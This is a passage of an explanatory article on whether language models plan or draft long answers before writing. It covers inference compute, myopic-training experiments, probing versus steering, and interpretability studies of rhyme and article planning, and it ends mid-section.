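# Do language models plan and draft long answers before they write them?

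## How a model writes an answer, and what is claimed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question in small pieces, one after another, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show those pieces on the screen as they arrive. Since at least 2023, researchers have studied whether anything like the whole answer exists inside the model before the first piece appears. They mostly record the numbers inside a model while it runs, and sometimes alter those numbers to see what changes. The question also matters to users. If the answer were complete before its first word, a long reply would only copy it out, and someone who asked for a single line would lose nothing.

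### From prompt to text

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Modular's *How does an LLM work?*, an introduction from a vendor of software for running models, uses the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog as an example. GPT-5's tokenizer splits it into ten tokens, one for each of the nine words and one for the full stop.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. One run through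 all the layers, called a forward pass, gives probabilities for only the next token.

Anything a model prepares in advance for an answer has to reach later positions through attention. Each layer computes three more lists from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of its value flows into the current position. Because nothing flows from later tokens to earlier ones, a token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token. They never change once computed, so the system can keep them for reuse in a store called the KV cache.

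The model then produces an answer in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, which is possible because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. According to *Framing LLM Inference*, when prefill ends, the system has the stored keys and values for every prompt token and the scores for the first output token.

Decoding, the second stage, produces one token at a time. The software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and starts a new forward pass. Modular gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Modular is a unified inference", where the next token could be "platform" (64%), "stack" (18%), "engine" (11%) or "service" (7%). If the software draws "stack", everything after it has to follow on from that word. A temperature setting makes the probabilities more or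 less even. Each new pass takes only the newest token as input, reads the stored keys and values of everything before it, and adds its own to the store. The loop stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Only the chosen token and the stored keys and values carry over from one forward pass to the next. Everything else is discarded, including the probabilities of the tokens that weren't chosen. The text so far fully determines the stored keys and values. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online engineering textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a naive version of the loop that stores nothing and reprocesses the entire text for each new token. This produces the same result but takes much more computation.

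This limits where a draft could be. If a model composed its answer during prefill, the draft would have to be stored in the prompt's keys and values, and it would be the same on every run, regardless of the random sampling afterwards. There is enough room for one. By Modular's figure, the stored keys and values for 8,000 tokens in Llama 3 8B, a small open model, take up about a gigabyte, or roughly 130 kilobytes per token, while a 1,000-word essay is about six kilobytes of plain text. These sizes don't show whether training leads a model to store an essay there.

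Nearly all models in wide use need a separate forward pass for each output token. Exceptions include speed-up methods that decode several coming tokens in parallel, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) mention in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Diffusion language models, still outside the mainstream, are another exception, since they start from noise and refine the whole response at once. Reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of reasoning before the visible answer, also need a separate pass for each token. As the software developer Armin Ronacher points out, that reasoning is just more text, which software routes into a separate channel.

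### The claim as an argument

Claims that language models plan have become fairly bold. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead" and that models may think on much longer horizons than a single word. Its evidence came from rhymed verse. Batson, one of its researchers, told VentureBeat that this kind of planning was "probably happening all over the place". *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), by Dong and colleagues, describes an initial phase of strong planning that gives an overview of the intended response.

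From there it is a short step to a much stronger claim about long answers. Written out, it has three premises:

1. *Early computing.* Most of the computing is over before the first word.
2. *Early result.* What the computing has produced by then is a draft of the answer, or at least a settled conclusion.
3. *Readout.* A short answer could come straight off that result.

People draw two conclusions from this, often together. One is that a short answer is as good as a long one. The other is that a short answer saves almost no computation, because the model has already done the work.

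"Brevity loses nothing" is a reason to prefer short answers, while "brevity saves nothing" implies that there is no point in shortening them. The first conclusion requires the early result and the readout, but not early computing, since a draft might take little computation to make. The second requires a strong form of early computing, in which the later tokens take negligible computation, and would follow from it even if no draft existed.

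It helps to have some requests in hand:

- What is the capital of Australia?
- Is 391 a prime number?
- Write a 1,000-word essay on the history of a town.

If a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is a complete answer. Three paragraphs about the city would add forward passes without making the answer more correct. Brevity may well lose nothing here while saving a good deal of computation, which is enough to show that the two conclusions are distinct.

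Suppose a user pastes a long contract into the prompt and then asks whether 391 is prime. A person without a calculator would try dividing by each prime in turn until 17 worked, giving 17 × 23. Because the model has to process the contract, it may do almost all of its computing before the first word of its reply, but it may not yet have tested 391 for factors. Evidence that a model does most of its computing early is not enough to show that it reaches an answer early.

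The essay is a different kind of request because it has no single conclusion. A one-line version would be a summary, not the thousand words on the town that the reader wanted. So for the essay, the argument requires a full draft.

"Cheap" is slippery as well. It can refer to computing, to waiting time or to accuracy.

Both stages use computing, measured as the number of arithmetic operations the hardware carries out. The amount depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

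Waiting time isn't proportional to the amount of arithmetic, because prefill processes many tokens at once and decoding must produce them one at a time. ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, describes processing the prompt as a single parallel step that determines the time to the first token, after which the remaining tokens are generated in sequence. Modular gives an example with assumed timings of 180 milliseconds for prefill and 22 for each decoding step. A one-token answer then arrives after about a fifth of a second, while a thousand-token answer takes about 22 seconds to finish. That is about a hundred times as long, but the hardware doesn't do a hundred times as much arithmetic. At every decoding step, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored keys and values from memory, which leaves much of its capacity for arithmetic idle unless the operator serves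 many users together. How To Scale Your Model estimates that one Google chip must process about 240 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory access, limits its speed. A prompt often contains that many tokens, but decoding an answer for a single user processes only one at a time.

Accuracy is the consideration that people most easily forget. A direct answer, one with no written reasoning before it, may take little computation and time but be wrong more often. This is a real risk for the question about 391. A model that writes out the divisions can use each result in later forward passes. If it answers immediately, it has to do all the work during prefill, before the single draw that selects "yes" or "no". The risk is small for the question about Canberra.

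### Plan, draft and commitment

The premise about an early result runs together several things that a model might have before it writes.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates planning with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan by selecting "rabbit" at the outset and choosing the words before it to lead to it. Both methods can produce the same line, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which one the model used. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) stresses that such a plan lies entirely within the model's hidden activations, unlike an outline or a chain of reasoning, which anyone can read on the page.

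*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the strictest definition. To count as planning, a model must have an internal representation of a coming word or concept, and that representation must have two effects. It must cause the model to produce the word more than one position later, and it must cause the model to produce a context into which the word fits. The paper's example of something that fails this test is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it processes "Texas", and removing the representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it has recalled a fact early rather than planned. The same applies to the capital of Australia.

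A draft is a stored version of the answer, detailed enough to fix most of its content and wording. A model could have many plans without having a draft, because a plan can fix much less. The plan to end a line on "rabbit", for example, fixes only one word. For the essay, a model might plan to finish with the closure of the town's railway, but a draft would also contain the founding, the fire, the mill, their order and most of the sentences about them.

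Commitment is the point after which a model's final conclusion no longer changes, whatever it goes on to write. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, ask when this point comes in models that write out their reasoning. To look for it, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, inserts a prompt partway through the reasoning that forces an immediate answer, then compares that answer with the one the model gives when left alone. A match at one moment is weaker than commitment, since the model might have changed its answer and changed it back, or might have changed it if a random draw had gone differently. A model could also be committed to a wrong answer, such as "391 is prime", from the first token on. And its conclusion may be final before it has drafted any of the explanation, either internally or in its output.

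All three differ from predictability, and most of the confusion comes from missing this difference. A stranger who sees only the essay request will guess that the essay runs to about a thousand words, opens with the founding of the town, moves forward in time and gets to the railway somewhere past the middle. Most of this will be right, even though no essay exists yet. With 391, the stranger can guess that the reply will mention factors or divisions, and can be certain that the answer will be yes or no. Hanna and Ameisen make the same point with a machine that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its output far ahead, even though the machine plans nothing.

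*LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to respect length limits, examines hidden states at the first generated token. It treats a high correlation with the eventual length as a sign that the model has "implicitly decided on the response length before generation commences". The model may have done so, but the correlation would exist even without a decision, because a prompt that asks for a thousand words states the length and a prompt that asks for a capital city all but implies it.

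*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's hidden states predict upcoming story events better than the text so far does. Four open models wrote 500 stories each, and the researchers tried to predict what type of event would come next: a change within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. One set of predictors used the model's hidden states, and another used only the text so far, as encoded by a separate system. For the next event, the hidden-state predictors did better in all four models, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. From the second event onward, they did not reliably beat both text-only predictors in any model, although they still beat the base rate for at least four events. So a careful reader of the story could match much of the model's apparent foresight at that distance. Jung and colleagues caution that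 a better encoding of the text might close the gap for the next event as well.

### What probes show, and what steering shows

The predictors that worked from hidden states in that experiment are called probes. To build one, a researcher runs a model on many prompts, saves the hidden states at a chosen position, and labels each with a fact about what the model wrote afterwards, such as the length of the answer or the animal in the story. The researcher then trains a small predictor to infer the label from the hidden state, and tests it on new prompts. If it does well, this shows only that the hidden state contains information about the later text in a form that a small predictor can extract.

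Steering goes further because the researcher changes the hidden states during a run and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The researcher can add a direction that a probe has found, delete a representation, or copy the hidden states from one prompt into a run on another. If pushing the hidden states toward "social event" produces more social events in the output, and an equal push in a random direction does not, then the output depends on what the researcher changed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) lists two weaknesses of the method. An attempt to remove a property may leave enough of it for the model to use, and it may damage neighbouring properties that then account for most of the effect.

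A probe can succeed where steering fails, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives two possible reasons. The information may be in the hidden state but the model may not use it. Or the hidden state may not contain the property as such, and a powerful probe may work it out from surface cues. Researchers guard against the second possibility with a control task, in which the probe learns arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the probe tells them little about the model. Such controls don't help with information that is present but unused. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, noted that early work had largely assumed that models use what probes find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probes as a source of hypotheses and confirming these by intervention or other means.

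Another reason to expect readable traces of later text, even where nothing looks ahead, is that what helps a model predict the next token may also help it predict tokens further on. Wu and colleagues call this "breadcrumbs" and contrast it with "pre-caching", in which a model computes something at one position that is useless there but helps later. A probe would find later text readable under either explanation. To separate the two, they trained models so that errors at later positions could not influence what the model learned to compute at earlier ones. This training badly hurt performance on an artificial task that rewards preparation. On ordinary language, small models of the GPT-2 class lost little, which favours breadcrumbs, but the share of pre-caching grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

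A probe can read information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use, and an experiment by Hanna and Ameisen suggests that this happens in practice. They reused a task from *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, in which a model continues a story by introducing a new animal. They trained probes on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, and for some models the probes predicted the coming animal quite well, with scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (out of 1) for Llama-3-8B. Then they took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden states of that last token, at every layer, from one prompt to the other. If the model had been using the information to choose the animal, the animal should have switched. It did so in under 10% of cases for every model they tried, and in most cases the animal did not change at all. The test is not conclusive, because the model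 may have held relevant information at other positions in the prompt, which were left unchanged, and Llama responded somewhat more than the other models. But the text also gave little sign that the models had prepared for a particular animal. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

Jung and colleagues found a similar gap between models. The event types were most readable in Gemma, but pushing along the probe's direction gave no comparable control over Gemma's stories in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. In OLMo, where the readings were a little poorer, strong pushes raised or lowered the share of social events as intended, though they somewhat reduced quality. The OLMo result does not establish that the model composes stories in advance. The push was on at the end of the prompt and at every decoding step after it, so it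 could have worked by influencing each event as the model wrote it, without any advance planning. The share of social events is also a single property of a story, and a model could firmly control it from the first token without having composed any of the story's sentences.

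## How much computing comes before the first word

The argument's first premise is that the model does most of its computing before it writes the first word. Simple arithmetic is enough to check this for any given prompt and answer.

### Counting operations

Most of a model's parameters are in matrices (large grids of numbers), and each forward pass multiplies a token's hidden states by these matrices. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a dense model with N parameters, which uses all of them for every token, needs about 2N operations per token. *How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post that works out speed limits from hardware data sheets, uses this rule and counts every parameter except the embedding parameters, which the system looks up rather than multiplies. For a model with 69 billion parameters, the rule gives about 139 billion operations per token.

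The cost is the same whether the model is reading a token or writing one. A prompt of P tokens takes about 2NP operations and an answer of A tokens about 2NA. (Strictly, the answer needs one pass fewer, because prefill already yields the scores for the first output token.) The share of the computing that comes before the first word is then

2NP / (2NP + 2NA) = P / (P + A)

The share of computing done before the first word doesn't depend on the size of the model. It is more than half if the prompt is longer than the answer, and less than half if the prompt is shorter.

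If the request for the essay on the history of a town and the chatbot's standing instructions total 200 tokens, and the essay is 1,000 tokens, the share is 200/1,200, or about 17%. For the long contract followed by the question about 391, a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 300 give a share of 10,000/10,300, or about 97%. So the premise is true for the contract but not for the essay. Any reasoning a model writes before its visible answer counts toward A, which lowers the share.

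Neither percentage depends on what the model has worked out. If the model stopped the essay after an opening sentence of 20 tokens, the share would rise from 17% to 91%, even though the model had done the same work before its first word.

In the contract case, the question about 391 comes at the end of the prompt. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model processes the whole contract without access to the question. If the question takes up 50 of the prompt's 10,000 tokens, the computing done on the other 9,950 can't be an attempt to answer it. The computing that could help, done on the question's 50 tokens, is about half a percent of the total, and writing the answer takes six times as much.

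In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, so most parameters are unused for any particular token. According to *How fast can an LLM go?*, almost all new models since Llama 3 have this design. For these models, N in the formula has to count only the active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total. This reduces the number of operations, but the share stays the same because N cancels.

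Long contexts lower the share of computing done before the first word. The 2N rule ignores attention, the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In the post's example, with the 69-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, attention adds only 2% to the operations. By the same formula, it would equal all the other work for a token with about 53,000 tokens before it. An answer token comes after the whole prompt, while the average prompt token comes after only half of it, so answer tokens take more computing and the early share falls. In the contract case, it would fall only from 97% to 94%, the square of P/(P + A), even if attention made up all the computing and the software skipped the useless comparisons with later tokens.

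Caching has a larger effect on the share of computing that comes before the first word. Many services keep the stored keys and values of text they have already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. If the user has already asked something about the contract, 9,900 of the 10,000 tokens may already be stored. The system then processes only the 100 new tokens before starting a 300-token answer, and the share drops from 97% to 25%. The model has the same information available either way, because the system processed the rest of the prompt during an earlier request.

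### Operations and waiting time

The share of the work that comes before the first word is very different when measured in seconds instead of operations. *How fast can an LLM go?* works through a case in which two Nvidia H100 chips run the 69-billion-parameter model for 64 users. Each user sends 1,024 tokens and receives 1,024, so half of the operations come before the first word.

Prefill for one prompt takes about 145 trillion operations. The two chips can together perform 3,960 trillion per second, so the first token could arrive after 36.6 milliseconds. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory traffic limits the speed of decoding. At each decoding step, the chips must fetch 69 gigabytes of parameters and another 16 gigabytes of stored keys and values for the 64 users. This takes 12.75 milliseconds at 6.7 terabytes per second, while the arithmetic for the 64 new tokens would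 need only about two milliseconds. The answer is complete after 1,024 steps, 13.1 seconds after the request, with prefill accounting for half of the operations but 0.3% of the time.

These are the best times the hardware allows. According to the post's comparison with published benchmarks, most real systems reach 20 to 50% of the possible performance.

The same method gives these shares for a single user who has both chips to themselves:

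| Prompt and answer | Operations before the first token | Waiting time before the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 1,000 tokens | 17% | 0.1% |
| 1,024 and 1,024 tokens | 50% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 and 300 tokens | 97% | 12% |

Even in the last case, where prefill does nearly all the arithmetic, the user waits about 0.4 seconds for the first token and another 3.2 seconds for the rest. *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) states that decoding generally uses most of the energy too, though this may not hold for requests as lopsided as the contract.

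The difference between output and prompt tokens is smaller for the operator than for the user, because 64 users share each decoding step. In the post's example, an output token takes about 0.2 milliseconds of machine time and a prompt token about 0.036, a ratio of between five and six. Operators can recover some of this time by processing pieces of new prompts during decoding steps, which would otherwise leave some arithmetic capacity idle. In this example, all of the prefill fits into that idle capacity. Companies that sell access by the token generally charge more for output than for input, partly because output takes more machine time.

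### What the early computing is for

During prefill, a model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, but the software keeps only the last prediction because the prompt already contains the next token at every earlier position. If the computing on earlier tokens goes mostly into the discarded predictions, much of it may do little for the answer.

Wu and colleagues compare two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, which differ on whether a model does computation that is useful only for later tokens. When a model processes the number in "Is 391 a prime number?", the next token is almost certainly "a", and testing 391 for factors would not help predict it. If the model tested for factors anyway because the result might be useful later, it would be pre-caching. The model may also encode that the sentence is a question about a number. That would be a breadcrumb, because it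 helps predict the next word and will still help when the reply begins.

Training on next-token prediction could produce pre-caching because the hidden states at one position are used both to predict the next token and to supply keys and values to every later position. In training, a model predicts each token of a text from the ones before it. The loss is a number that is high when the model gave the actual tokens little probability. The training software computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

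If θᵢ denotes the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss at position j, then the full gradient is the sum of the gradients of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ over all pairs with i ≤ j. When i = j, the term trains the model to predict the next token at that position. When i < j, the term trains the model to compute something at position i that helps its prediction at position j, even if it doesn't help at i. So the fact that a model was only trained to predict the next token doesn't show that it can't prepare for later ones.

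Wu and colleagues trained models with the terms for later positions removed, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read the hidden states of earlier positions, but any help they provide is accidental. The researchers define the myopia gap as the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one, and they estimated it by training one model of each kind. A large gap means a model needs pre-caching to do well on that kind of data, and a small gap means breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

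### A task that rewards preparation

They first built an artificial task in which preparing ahead should help. At each position the model receives a random number x and a marker that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. When the marker is 0, the correct output is x. When it is 1, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. An efficient model would compute sin(10x) for each number as it arrives and store the result, so that a later position only has to add ten stored values. A model that stored nothing would have to compute ten sines at once within a single layer, which is much harder for a small network.

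At p = 0.01, most of this preparation is never used, because the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. The ordinary model still learned to prepare. Its loss, divided by p to make the settings comparable, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. At p = 1, where every position needs the sum, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0074 and the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than always outputting zero.

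Probe results supported this reading. After the ordinary model's first layer, a probe could recover the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it could recover the earlier sines too. The probe could not have computed the sines itself, because it could only take weighted sums and x has almost no linear correlation with sin(10x).

This result shows that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can learn to prepare for later outputs. It doesn't show that they plan, in the sense of representing something they will write. The stored sines are values the model may use to calculate a later output, and it stores them when nothing in its input indicates whether it will need them.

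Multiplication is a more natural case. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. When one number had at most three digits, ordinary and myopic models both got nearly every answer right. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

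They then padded the numbers with extra zeros, which add tokens but no information. This improved the ordinary model and made the myopic one worse. They explain that the ordinary model uses the forward passes on the zeros to work on the product. Training doesn't reward a myopic model for doing that, because the next token after a padding zero is usually another zero. So a model can do useful work on tokens that seem to contribute nothing. This matters for 391, where any early test for factors would have to happen while the model processes a few words of the question.

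### Ordinary language, up to 2.8 billion parameters

On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch in both ways, on 4.6 million passages from a collection of web search data. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopia gap was 0.12. This means the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability, as a geometric average. A third model, which used only the current token as input, had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from context, without any training signal to prepare for later tokens.

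A small gap shows that GPT-2 could do nearly as well without preparing for later text, but it might prepare anyway. To check this, the researchers froze the ordinary model and trained a second network to predict only the next token, using the frozen model's hidden states for all earlier positions. The second network was not trained to help with later tokens, yet its loss was only 0.02 lower than GPT-2's. GPT-2 therefore sacrifices very little accuracy on the next token to help with later ones.

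The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of open models released in 2023, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They concluded that the largest models were "planning for the future" in a way that small models could not.

I would not put that much weight on the Pythia trend.

All the models started from checkpoints from ordinary training, because training the larger ones from scratch would have taken too much data. Part of the gap may therefore be there because the myopic training was too short for the models to adapt fully. The measurements on GPT-2 and Pythia also used training passages of only 64 tokens, so they can't detect preparation for a sentence several hundred tokens away.

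Chatbots may prepare more than these models do because of how they are trained. Developers commonly turn a language model into a chatbot by training it on sample conversations and counting only the errors in the replies. The training signal at nearly every position in the prompt then comes entirely from later text. None of these experiments covers that stage of training.

### Later tests

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since leading models are far larger than 2.8 billion parameters. No one seems to have published a myopia gap for a bigger model, perhaps because measuring one would mean training the model twice. Later work approaches the question indirectly, mostly with models that are no larger.

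Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained tiny four-layer models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap for GPT-2, a much larger model. The data and the length of training differed, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they make it hard to treat the myopia gap as a simple function of model size. The myopic models still represented grammar, since probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for a broader property, how far into the story a passage came.

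Rofin and colleagues also add circuit sharing, an explanation that the contrast between pre-caching and breadcrumbs leaves out. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to compute something because this helps at one position, it will tend to compute the same thing at others, even where this doesn't help predict the next token. A model can therefore hold information that is useful only later, even though training didn't reward it for preparing at that point.

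For a larger model, they used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and split its hidden states into thousands of separate features. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens, within a window of about ten. Then they trained a simple predictor of tokens up to five places ahead and checked which features it relied on. Features with mostly delayed effects tended to contribute less to this predictor than features with immediate effects.

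The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, at least as an explanation of why later tokens are readable. It is less clearly evidence against preparation. Removing the features with delayed effects did change later predictions, but those features weren't the ones a simple predictor could use to name the coming words. A probe may be unable to read most of what a model prepares. If so, a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has prepared nothing.

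In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden state's two tasks, storing information for later positions and predicting the next token, interfere with each other. They gave models an extra step after each token so that the models could do the two tasks in separate steps. Compared with standard models, this lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. The larger reduction at 1.7 billion looks like further evidence that preparation matters more in larger models.

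A control experiment in the same paper suggests that the improvement grew with model size because of the additional computing, not because the two jobs were separated. The control version had the same extra step but still made one step do both jobs. It captured 0.021 of the improvement in the smallest model and 0.048 in the largest, which leaves about 0.02 for the separation itself at every size. The conflict between the two jobs appears to be real but small, and it did not increase over this range. Storing information for later also includes remembering what the text has said, which any model must do whether or not it has planned the rest of the answer.

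Some researchers train models to predict several tokens ahead, partly to make them faster. *L-MTP* (2025) reports that larger models were less accurate at this than smaller ones in every family it tested, the opposite of the Pythia trend, and attributes this to short-sightedness caused by next-token training. But the predictions came from extra components that the researchers attached to existing models, and accuracy rose when those components had more training data. The components may have been harder to attach to the larger models. *LightMTP* (2026) found that, at the scale it tested, making future tokens easier to read from a model eventually made its next-token predictions worse. If that holds more widely, ordinary training would tend to limit how much information a model holds about distant words.

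How far ahead a model prepares probably depends on the task as much as on the model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured the overlap between a model's computing before its output and the tokens it then wrote. For strings generated by a formal grammar, the overlap was mainly with the next few tokens and declined steadily after that. For models trained to find a path through a network of points, it stayed comparatively high for later steps. Like a successful probe, this overlap doesn't show that the models used the information.

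## Planning a word or a line ahead

Anthropic's claim that Claude plans many words ahead comes from the best-known steering experiment on planning, which used two lines of verse about a rabbit.

### The carrot couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it chose the most likely token at each step.

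To find out how Haiku produced "rabbit", the researchers used a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates Haiku's feed-forward layers with 30 million features. A feature is a number that is zero on most text and rises on one kind of content, such as a particular word. They traced which features contributed to "rabbit", which earlier features contributed to those, and so on back through the text.

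The researchers traced an important part of Haiku's choice of "rabbit" back to the newline token, which marks the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" led to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, and these contributed to the features that produced "rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with sound and meaning combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

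Such a trail is only a hypothesis, because the transcoder is an imperfect copy of the model. So the researchers tested it by changing the features in Haiku itself. In one test they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token position after another, and it affected the last word only at the newline.

The words before the rhyme changed as well. The researchers traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features strengthened other features that become active before comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". This is the strongest part of the evidence, because if the model chose a rhyme only at the end of the line, "rabbit" would not have influenced the earlier word "like".

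The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line on the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally ended on "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One published success for "rabbit" ends on "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

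The 70% is the share of poems in which Haiku followed a plan that the researchers had inserted, not the share in which it plans unaided. On unaided planning, Lindsey and colleagues report only that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have failed to detect the plan, or Haiku may not have had one. The researchers also caution that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes.

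### An article before its noun

In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, a model plans forward when a representation causes it to write a later word, and plans backward when that representation also causes it to write a context that suits the word. In their simplest test, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an" instead of the more common "a", it must already be using some information about "accountant".

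They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which needed "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

The small models failed even though they had the knowledge they needed. In a similar task, some dogs left a group, and the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number that remained. The small models got the number right but the verb wrong, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

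Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun inside the models at the word "is". When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

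The researchers tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, with no planning circuit in between. When they boosted the noun features while freezing all the others, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must normally pass through intermediate features that favour "a" or "an". A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning, but this explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

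This is good evidence of planning two tokens ahead. The result didn't carry over well to Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la". The models got at most 60% of the "la" cases right, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features to change. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for constructions common enough to matter in training.

### A procedure for detecting plans

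In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues turn a similar definition into a procedure that doesn't fix in advance how far ahead to look. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B. For each token the model is about to write, the procedure has four main steps:

1. Find a set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the prediction. This cuts about four million candidates per prompt to between 20,000 and 30,000.
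2. Keep the features that point to a token the model will write later. Each feature adds a direction to the hidden state, and the researchers check which vocabulary tokens that direction favours most.
3. Subtract those directions and let the model write on. The features count as a plan only if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears.
4. Work backward to the earliest position at which the subtraction still has this effect.

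The researchers call it improvisation when a feature points to the later token but matters only just before that token. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt or if the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

Gemma completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", a line about as good as Claude's, but the procedure found no plan. Features for "t" sounds and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined only at the last word.

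Of 60 short Python exercises that Gemma had solved, the procedure classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unclassified. In one exercise, Gemma had to sort pairs by their second element. The comma before the sorting rule depended on features for the "1" that Gemma wrote eight tokens later to select that element. Suppressing those features made Gemma close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

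The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which lacks the later training on instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure it had two targets, a correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign led it to the right formula. So the base model could plan, but it sometimes planned for the wrong target.

That exercise, on tetrahedral numbers, also shows that the criteria are too loose. The procedure traces the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. Judging by the wording the exercises share, "find" comes before the words that name the kind of number, so the hidden state at "find" can't contain a plan for the formula. Subtracting from that hidden state must have disrupted the model's later computation in some other way, and the procedure counted the disruption as evidence of a plan.

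### Steering rhymes in open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the couplet result without a transcoder, on 23 models that anyone can inspect, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's hidden states over 85 first lines at a single token, either the last word or the newline. Subtracting one sound's average from another's gave a direction from the first sound to the second. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the hidden state at the same token of a new first line and let the model write the second line.

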